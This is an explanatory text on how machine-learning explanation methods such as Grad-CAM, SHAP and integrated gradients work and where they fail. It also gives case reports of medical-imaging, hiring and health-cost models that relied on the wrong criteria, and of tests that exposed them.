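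A common baseline for images is an all-black picture. The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel in the image, so these pixels get no attribution even if the network depends on them. This matters when diagnosing a collapsed lung, because the air around the lung looks black on an X-ray.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the inside of the network instead of the pixels. An image network turns a picture into a stack of grids called feature maps, in which each cell records how strongly some pattern is present in that part of the picture. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give the two steps. The weight of map k is the average slope of the score over its cells, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero:

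αₖ = average over cells of ∂y/∂Fₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖFₖ)

Here Fₖ is the map and y is the network's raw score for, say, pneumonia. Suppose one map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in the top right corner, and another has a weight of −1 and a value of 3 in the top left. The weighted sum is 2 in the top right and −3 in the top left. The heatmap shows only the top right, although the evidence against pneumonia was stronger. The heatmap is also coarse, because a common type of network shrinks a 224-pixel X-ray to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Even when a heatmap covers a tumour, as Akter and colleagues point out, the network may have relied on something else.

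#### From single readings to knocks

An attribution for each vibration reading would not tell an engineer whether a bearing monitor relies on 108 knocks a second. Chen and colleagues therefore compute Shapley values for a different description of the record:

CS(f, α) = ∫ |STFT(f, t)|² e^(−2πiαt) dt

STFT(f, t) measures how strongly the record vibrates at pitch f around time t, and the integral measures how regularly this strength pulses at rate α. If a crack makes the housing ring 108 times a second at a pitch of 3,000 vibrations a second, it stands out at the pair (f, α) = (3,000, 108). The program removes such a component from this description, converts the result back into a vibration record, and runs the unchanged network on it. The explanation is therefore expressed in pitches and pulse rates, which mechanics can judge.

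### Counterfactual explanations and concept tests

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the real and the altered case. The program raises λ until the output comes close enough to y′.

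Suppose the employer's cutoff is 1.5. A candidate with five years' experience who failed the test scores 1 and is rejected. The score would have been 1.5 with 7.5 years' experience, or 3.5 with five years and a pass. Both explanations are true, and which change is smaller depends on how the distance measure weighs two and a half years of work against one test. A counterfactual gives the candidate something to act on, and finding it does not require access to the weights. But it describes only one way to meet the cutoff, and some counterfactuals are useless as advice, such as being ten years younger.

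Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test whether a network uses a concept that people can name. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. A doctor might collect images that show tiny aneurysms in the eye and a set of random images for comparison. The program runs both sets through the network, records the values of the units in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction v that points from the random images towards the concept is the concept vector. For a new case, the program multiplies v by the slopes of the score for the same units:

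sensitivity = ∇h · v

where h is the part of the network from that layer to the score. If the result is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of cases in a class for which this is so. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept images and discard concepts that do no better.

In the tiny network from the opening section, the slopes (before the conversion to a 0–100 scale) are 2 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. If the concept "career changer" had the vector (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so a step towards the concept would lower the score. But someone has to think of the concept first, and the example images may share something besides the concept. If all the aneurysm images came from one camera, the vector might partly represent the camera.

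### Many true explanations of one score

For the candidate with ten years' experience and a test pass, the methods give these results:

| Method | Experience | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, or the gradient | 5 | 4 |
| LIME, with weights halved per removal | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, compared with ten years and a failed test | 0 | 4 |
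| Shapley values, background half of each kind | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Does removing it reverse the decision at a cutoff of 1.5? | Yes | No |

None of these is wrong, because they measure different things. Occlusion measures how many points the candidate would lose without one property. Shapley values divide the candidate's lead over someone else among the properties, so they depend on who that other person is. The last row shows only whether a property changes the decision, regardless of the size of the score. Without the test, the candidate still has 2 points and passes, but without the experience, the candidate has only 1 point and fails.

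An employer could truthfully say that experience contributed the most points or none, depending on which comparison it chose. The number means little to the candidate unless the employer also states the method and the baseline. The table also doesn't show whether experience is a good reason for hiring, and no explanation method computes that.

### What attributions cannot tell a user about a change

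People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. A rejected borrower might want to know whether a higher income would help, which researchers call recourse. A hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot be relied on for either purpose.

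Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each property, each property gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

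Three models that use only years of experience show the problem. The candidate has ten years, the baseline is zero, and the score follows straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | 0 years | 5 years | 10 years | 11 years | Attribution to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 70 | 75 | +50 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 70 | 68 | +50 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

When a model uses a single property, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at ten years minus the score at zero. Models A and B therefore both get +50, although an eleventh year raises the score in A and lowers it in B. In model C the attribution is zero, even though an eleventh year lowers the score by 10 points.

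Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many properties. Pick any behaviour near the case, such as a rising or falling score, and any attribution. They construct a model that has both. It depends on only one property, so linearity reduces the problem to the one in the table, and they can then bend the curve far from the case until the attribution comes out as desired. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the rising model from the falling one. Whatever rule the person uses to turn attributions into answers,

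specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule recognises a falling score as falling, and specificity is the chance that it recognises a rising score as rising. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, so it does as well as the rule.

The theorem assumes a property that can vary continuously around the case, and a baseline that includes some values outside the range the user cares about. The type of model must also be flexible enough for its output to bend as the theorem requires. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and attributions give the right answer for them.

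A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It proves that misleading models exist among those a network could represent, but training might rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by calculating how often the sign of an attribution is wrong for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have different signs for 25% to 50% of the curves.

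They also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks from different random starts and examined 20 test cases. To measure a property's actual effect, they made 20 copies of a case, varied that property within 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at identifying which properties affect the score and which direction of change raises it. The plain gradient, a smoothed version of it, and LIME did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a property, however, so they are weaker evidence about whole regions such as a watermark, which are more useful to explain than single pixels.

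People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used Shapley values to decide which patients a clinical trial could safely admit. When an entry requirement had a value near zero, those researchers concluded that it "had no effect" on the measured benefit of treatment, but Model C shows why that does not follow.

### Shapley values that favour irrelevant properties

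Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values on different grounds, starting from a logical definition of relevance. A set of properties guarantees the decision if, as long as those properties keep their values, nothing else about the case can change the output. The set is minimal if removing any property would lose the guarantee. A property is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

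Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes-or-no properties. In hiring terms, every candidate with a certificate scores 1. Those without it score 1.5 if they passed a test and −0.5 if they failed. For a candidate with the certificate, the test is irrelevant, since the score is 1 either way. Now compute the Shapley values for a candidate who has the certificate and passed the test, assuming that all four combinations are equally common:

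| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Certificate | 1 |
| Test passed | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The certificate raises the average by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The test adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is 0.25. The irrelevant test therefore gets all the credit, even though the certificate is the only property that matters. These values are exact, so a more precise version of SHAP would not help.

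*Explainability is Not a Game* shows how a model's predictions for other people produce such results. In its example, a college uses a model to predict how many activities a student will join, and the model always predicts 1 for honours students. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for honours, 0.08 for the city and −0.5 for science. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, the values become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. Honours moves from last to first in absolute size, although the predictions for honours students stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues give the same cause for part of the problem they identify, since attributions with a baseline depend on what the model does far from the case being explained.

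Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such examples exist for models with any number of properties above a small minimum, though some of the results require an odd or an even number. In one example, a model with four yes-or-no properties outputs 1 when the fourth property and exactly two of the other three are present, and 0 otherwise. When all four are present, the first three guarantee an output of 0 whether or not the fourth is present. Yet the fourth has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

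The existence proofs don't show how common the problem is. Huang and Marques-Silva also calculated minimum numbers of affected models, but these are very low. For five properties, the minimum is 14 rules in which a relevant property gets zero, out of more than four billion. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports a more informative, complete count for four properties. In over 99% of the rules, some irrelevant property got a value other than zero, and in over 55%, an irrelevant property ranked above a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant property came first. However, the count gives equal weight to every possible rule, including many that no employer or hospital would use, and training doesn't pick rules at random.

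These results also assume that all combinations of properties are equally common, which is rarely true of applicants or patients. The results mostly concern yes-or-no properties, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) has since given an example with a continuous score and continuous properties.

#### Replies and repairs

Defenders of SHAP can reply that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. In the certificate example, the zero means that learning about the certificate raises the expected score in one order and lowers it equally in the other. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that nobody has found a meaning for these numbers that would not mislead decision-makers. It also quotes earlier advocates of the method who had promised that a property without influence gets zero. This seems a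 fair criticism of how people describe SHAP. It does not show that the calculation is useless to someone who knows what it averages, but few applicants or doctors would know.

Other defenders of SHAP point to its results. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites SHAP's role in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations that Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. The critics reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour, and they are right about the citations. Discoveries that later experiments confirmed are better evidence, but they show only that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses.

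The critics blame the averages that SHAP uses for v(S), not Shapley values in general. In the 2024 paper they propose setting v(S) to 1 if the properties in S guarantee the decision and to 0 if they don't. The certificate then gets a Shapley value of 1 and the test gets 0. With this definition, a property gets 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

The 2024 paper proves that the repaired SHAP values are NP-hard to compute even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP values are easy to compute. The repaired values are easy to compute for a model written out as a complete table of cases, but anyone with that table can look up the answer. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that the difficulty cannot be avoided, because deciding whether a property is relevant is already hard for very simple kinds of model. A post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023),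 makes the same complaint about the field in general, that the guarantees hold in simple settings but little can be concluded from them about deep networks with many inputs.

For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only on a sample of cases and estimate the new values from that. Their 2026 paper compares the resulting rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap among the top properties) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data, and 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The low figures show that the choice of definition matters on real data, but they don't show that SHAP's rankings are the wrong ones, because the comparison takes the critics' definition as the standard.

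### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often common explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then used the answers to define measures, such as whether two methods pick the same top properties, rank them in the same order, and give them the same sign. They compared six methods on six types of model and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed.

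When researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, the participants mostly used rules of thumb. Some preferred the method that was newer or had a better theory behind it, and others chose the explanation that fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that describe the model accurately. If a recruiting model marks down CVs containing the word "women's", an explanation that leaves this out will look more reasonable than one that includes it. An organisation being audited can also manipulate explanations, so an auditor should not rely on the ones it supplies.

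Some disagreements between methods have simple causes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a comparison is meaningful only if all the methods explain the same number. A network's final probability and the raw score behind it are different numbers, even though they put cases in the same order. Using different baselines also causes disagreements. Using the same output and baseline throughout removes these differences, but occlusion and Shapley values would still disagree about our candidate.

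Other disagreements come from the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two properties carry the same information, like the knocking and the hum in the previous section, no ranking of properties can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking has to put either the knocking or the hum first, and a stable one has to keep the same order across equally accurate models. But one of these models relies more on the knocking and another more on the hum, so a ranking that is faithful to each has to change between them. One option is to report a tie, from which the engineer would at least learn that the data cannot separate the two.

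Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful either. With a zero baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients give exactly the same attributions for our candidate, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both.

### Testing a narrow question directly

The impossibility results concern single numbers meant to serve many purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest first choosing the exact question, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. An analyst can add a year of experience to a candidate's record and see whether the score improves. To test whether a watermark matters, a hospital can vary it while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. In their experiments, twenty runs were enough to establish the correct answers against which they judged the attributions. They also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes,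 while SHAP and integrated gradients are not.

An explanation can also report the joint effect of properties that work together, instead of dividing it between them. Our hiring rule gives a score of 0 with neither property, 2 with only ten years' experience, 1 with only the test and 6 with both. An analyst can report this as 2 points for the experience, 1 for the test and 3 more for having both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly gives credit to whole groups of properties. It proves that separate attributions fail even for extremely simple models in which one group of properties is correlated, and shows that group attributions can succeed.

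A direct test shows only how the model responds to the particular change being tested. Passing the hiring test adds 4 points for a candidate with ten years' experience but 1 point for a candidate with none, so a result for one candidate may not hold for the next. Trying every combination of 30 yes-or-no properties would take over a billion runs. The tester also has to make a realistic change without altering anything else, which is easy for a name on a résumé but harder for a shadow on an X-ray. People also won't test whether the model relies on a watermark unless someone already suspects it does.

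## Case reports: trained models found to use the wrong criteria

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved ImageChecker, a program that searched mammograms for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common point. Its developers knew the criteria because they had programmed them. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, contrasts such programs with neural networks, which get their criteria from training. Networks can learn wrong criteria, and the published cases differ a good deal in how people discovered them.

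### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Testing on cases from a source not used in training is called external validation. They measured performance by the AUC, as Vieira and colleagues did for bearings. Here the AUC is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

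A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 93.1% on new patients from the two institutions combined, but only 81.5% on patients in Indiana. It also did worse on each institution separately, with an AUC of 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. The higher combined score must have come from something other than the lungs, because mixing two sets of images does not make lungs easier to read. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network that can tell where an image comes from can raise its combined AUC by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score.

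Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by institution alone gives an AUC of 86.1%. We can check this roughly from the dataset sizes. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random, sorting by institution ranks the pneumonia image higher 73% of the time and lower 2% of the time. In the other 25% of draws, both images come from the same place, and a coin toss gets half of those right, which brings the total to about 86%.

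The researchers then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They put together five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, always with 5% pneumonia overall but with the cases divided differently:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
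| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

A developer who saw only the third column would choose the network in the first row, which did worst in Indiana. Every figure comes from images held back from training, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. It is closer to the failure of the bearing networks in the study by Vieira and colleagues, the clearest recent example from industry. Those networks passed their tests by recognising individual bearings.

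To find out which parts of an X-ray reveal its hospital, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the left or right side of the body. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Because the heatmaps come from this network and not from one that detects pneumonia, they show only that the hospital is easy to identify. The evidence that pneumonia networks use this cue comes from the experiment with the five datasets.

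Training on images from a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or from the emergency department, with no mistakes in more than 6,000 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers only noticed this when they looked through the images by hand.

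The Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so the true AUC, estimated at 81.5%, could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 88.5%. Networks trained on only one of the institutions did not do significantly worse on Indiana images than on images from that institution. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates also came from labelling, since Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

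### COVID-19 networks and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that six of these studies took positive images from one set of sources and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label, as the hum of the test rig did in the bearing example.

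They rebuilt a dataset of this kind with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset in which both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave reports that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 99% on held-back images from the same dataset, but between 70% and 76% on images from the other. Since guessing gives an AUC of 50%, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs and much simpler models showed the same drop, which suggests that the data caused it rather than the number of weights.

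To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues then drew heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the side of the body, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn positive X-rays into negative-looking ones and the reverse. It made the lungs paler or darker, which is medically sensible, but it also added and removed the letters and changed the edges of the picture.

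Both methods can only suggest which features the network uses, so the researchers tested those features by editing real images. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. They then repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of those raised the negative patient's odds by more, and none lowered the positive patient's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Because these results come from individual images, they show that the network used the markers and the shoulders, but not how much a typical score depended on them.

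The external test was too easy, because the patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, and a network could use that shortcut in either one. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, at hospitals new to them. Some of the remaining 70% to 76% may therefore come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That seems likely, but none of their experiments measures the share directly.

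Networks for detecting a collapsed lung provide a clearer example of a shortcut that works across hospitals. According to DeGrave, researchers found that such networks relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so a network that relies on them can still pass external validation. But the network is supposed to help patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been diagnosed, and those patients have no drain.

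### Ink, skin and colour

Winkler and colleagues studied a skin-cancer classifier that was approved for use in Europe. According to DeGrave, they compared its output for the same skin before and after someone drew on it with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use to mark where they will cut. Doctors are more likely to mark a mole that worries them, which probably made ink a useful predictor in the training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the model rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there was ink beside them, and that its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly clears, dropped significantly.

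This kind of test needs no access to the network's weights and no explanation method, but someone first has to suspect a particular criterion, such as ink. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, tried to find criteria that nobody had thought of. They examined five classifiers that separate melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from moles and other harmless growths that resemble it. Two came from academic research, two were smartphone apps, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition.

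For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative network to redraw a photograph in two versions, one the classifier would call benign and one it would call malignant. They designed the training so that this network would change only what affected the classifier's score. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see in their own words.

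The most common difference, noted in most pairs, was how dark the mole was. Dermatologists also treat a darker mole as more worrying, and the classifiers shared other criteria with them, such as the number of colours in the mole. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the mole, including its hair, its fine grooves and how pink it was. A pinker picture made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to classify the mole as benign, and made the app Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant.

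The researchers checked the result for pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs and rerunning all five classifiers. The scores moved in the directions expected from the generated pairs. They could not do the same check for most of the other criteria, so the evidence for those comes from the generated images. No reliable technique exists, for example, for removing an irregular pigment pattern from a photograph without altering anything else.

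It was not always clear whether a criterion the classifiers used was a good one. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of age or sun exposure, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses the spots for diagnosis. The tint of a photograph is much harder to defend as a criterion, because it depends on the lamp and the camera. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", and the effect was most noticeable in the one known to have trained only on light skin. It is unclear from the pairs whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune their products for light skin.

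None of the five classifiers did well on photographs from Stanford clinics, which included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases and were not in any classifier's training data. Scanoma matched the dermatologists most often on which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate at diagnosis.

Dermatologists can only describe differences they notice, so this method will miss patterns that people can't see or have no name for. A follow-up study gives an idea of how much it might miss. In *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals that let networks work out a patient's race, age or sex from a medical image. The signals they identified accounted for about 42% of the networks' performance in dermatology and only about 15% in radiology.

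### Words on a résumé and books on a shelf

There is less evidence about hiring models, because outsiders rarely see them. Amazon's own specialists discovered the fault in its recruiting tool. Dastin reports that by 2015 the company had realised the tool was not rating candidates for software jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down the word "women's" and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés.

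Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that discriminated against women. That could happen because a model with some 50,000 terms to choose from has many that are weakly associated with being a man. Someone listing terms to remove would be unlikely to think of the verb "executed", and deleting it would leave the others in place. It's unclear how the criterion affected accuracy. Dastin reports that the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down, but this could have had many causes.

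In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that rates applicants' personalities from video interviews. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes the tests. The journalists had an actress change her appearance between recordings. The software rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When the journalists darkened the video of a Black woman, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. It rated another applicant much more conscientious when he had a bookshelf or a picture behind him instead of a plain wall. Changing the sound made little difference, although the company said the software took sound into account.

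Retorio replied that such factors influence ordinary job interviews as well. They do, but this explains the criterion without justifying it. Retorio's *Culture assessment* also claims that only factors within the applicant's control affect the results. Applicants can control a bookshelf and, in a narrow sense, a headscarf, but neither affects how well someone does a job. They may not even be able to control the lighting in a rented room.

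The actress's personality can't have changed between two recordings, so the software must have been wrong about at least one of them. There is no accuracy figure for this case, and one would be hard to produce because nobody knows her true conscientiousness. The test covered only a few people, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for applicants in general. The University of Cambridge's demonstration *Personality Machine* lets visitors watch their personality score change with the lighting or a pair of glasses, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company.

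Another simple check is to give a tool an input that should fail. *Danke for the interview* describes a reporter who answered in German when she tried two products that score job interviews. MyInterview rated her a 73% match for a job, and a spokesperson said its software scored her voice rather than the content of her answers. Curious Thing gave her six out of nine for her English.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

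*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that was trained to predict an unsuitable label, whereas the models so far used a bad cue to predict a reasonable one. American health systems used it to choose patients for a programme that offers extra nurses and appointments to people with complex health needs. The model used a year of insurance records to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. It may not have been a neural network, but any model trained on the same label would have the same problem.

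The model predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked whether the scores predicted cost equally well for both groups would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with the patients' health. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

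The reason is that Black patients' care costs $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including difficulty with transport, lack of time off work and mistrust of doctors. The developers had left race out of the model's inputs, but this did not prevent the bias, which came from the label. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

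The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. When the label was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The highest-risk group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, but this is a loss only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients.

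Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

An explanation method would probably not have exposed this fault. A faithful explanation would list past bills, diagnoses and medicines, which all sensibly predict cost, and would not mention race. A reader would have to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict to see the problem.

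### How the faults came to light

External validation exposed the flaws in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks without anyone having to guess the shortcut beforehand. But a drop in accuracy does not identify the cause, and accuracy may not drop if the same shortcut works at the new hospital. External validation would not have exposed the cost model's flaw unless the new data included a better measure of need. Controlled changes to the input give stronger evidence, but someone must first think of what to change, as a journalist did with the bookshelf.

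Explanation methods were most useful for suggesting which criteria a network might be using. Heatmaps pointed to the shoulders in the COVID-19 images, and the generated pairs pointed to grooves in the skin, neither of which is an obvious thing to check. DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not use a network until someone has examined it with such methods. Their own work supports also requiring a test of what the methods suggest, because they needed edited images to confirm what the heatmaps suggested. DeGrave notes that the developers of several COVID-19 networks had published only one to three heatmaps each. So few images can easily miss a shortcut. Heatmaps are also a poor way to find criteria such as tint, which covers the whole image.

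Case reports don't establish how often models fail, and these cases aren't a representative sample. Researchers and journalists look for faults where they expect them and rarely write about models that pass every check. The COVID-19 study also used a particularly bad method of collecting data because that method was common at the time. DeGrave writes that the extent of the problem in medical imaging is unknown.

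In two of the five comparisons by Zech and colleagues, however, the networks did not do significantly worse on the outside data. They also cite a large study of eye-disease networks whose AUC at other hospitals ranged from 88.9% to 98.3%. According to DeGrave, a few medical AI systems have shown real benefits in clinical trials that followed patients forward in time. A model that only detected metal tokens would struggle to do well in such a trial, although a good result doesn't show which criteria a model uses.

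## Controlled tests of explanations for medical images and machine sensors

Heatmaps helped researchers find the shortcuts in COVID-19 networks, but the researchers still had to edit X-rays to confirm what the heatmaps suggested. A doctor or engineer who sees a heatmap next to a score has no time for that and needs to know beforehand how far to trust it. Researchers use several tests to find out:

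| Test | What the researcher does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and redraws the heatmap | Whether the heatmap depends on what the network learned |
| Deletion and insertion | Removes or restores parts of the input, starting with the highlighted ones | Whether the highlighted parts affect the output |
| Overlap | Compares the heatmap with an outline drawn by an expert | Whether the heatmap falls where an expert would look |
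| Noise | Changes the input very slightly and redraws the heatmap | Whether trivial changes alter the explanation |
| Retraining | Trains the network again from a new random start | Whether the explanation holds for another copy of the network |

Randomisation, deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness. Overlap with the outline is closer to a measure of plausibility, since the network may have relied on something outside the outline. Adding noise and retraining the network are tests of stability, but a stable heatmap can still be unfaithful.

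### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if its heatmap looks the same as before, the heatmap can't be describing what the trained network learned.

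The heatmaps of the plain gradient and of Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced the same heatmaps even when every weight was random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks where the brightness of a picture changes and uses no neural network. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a heatmap would probably conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

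The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average slope. Black pixels therefore always get zero, whatever the slopes are. For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, where the last two belong to a pen stroke. If the trained network's slopes are 2, −1, 3 and 2, the attributions are 0, 0, 2.7 and 2. Random slopes of −1, 2, −2 and 1.5 give 0, 0, −1.8 and 1.5. The stroke stands out both times, but the attribution for its first pixel changes from positive to negative.

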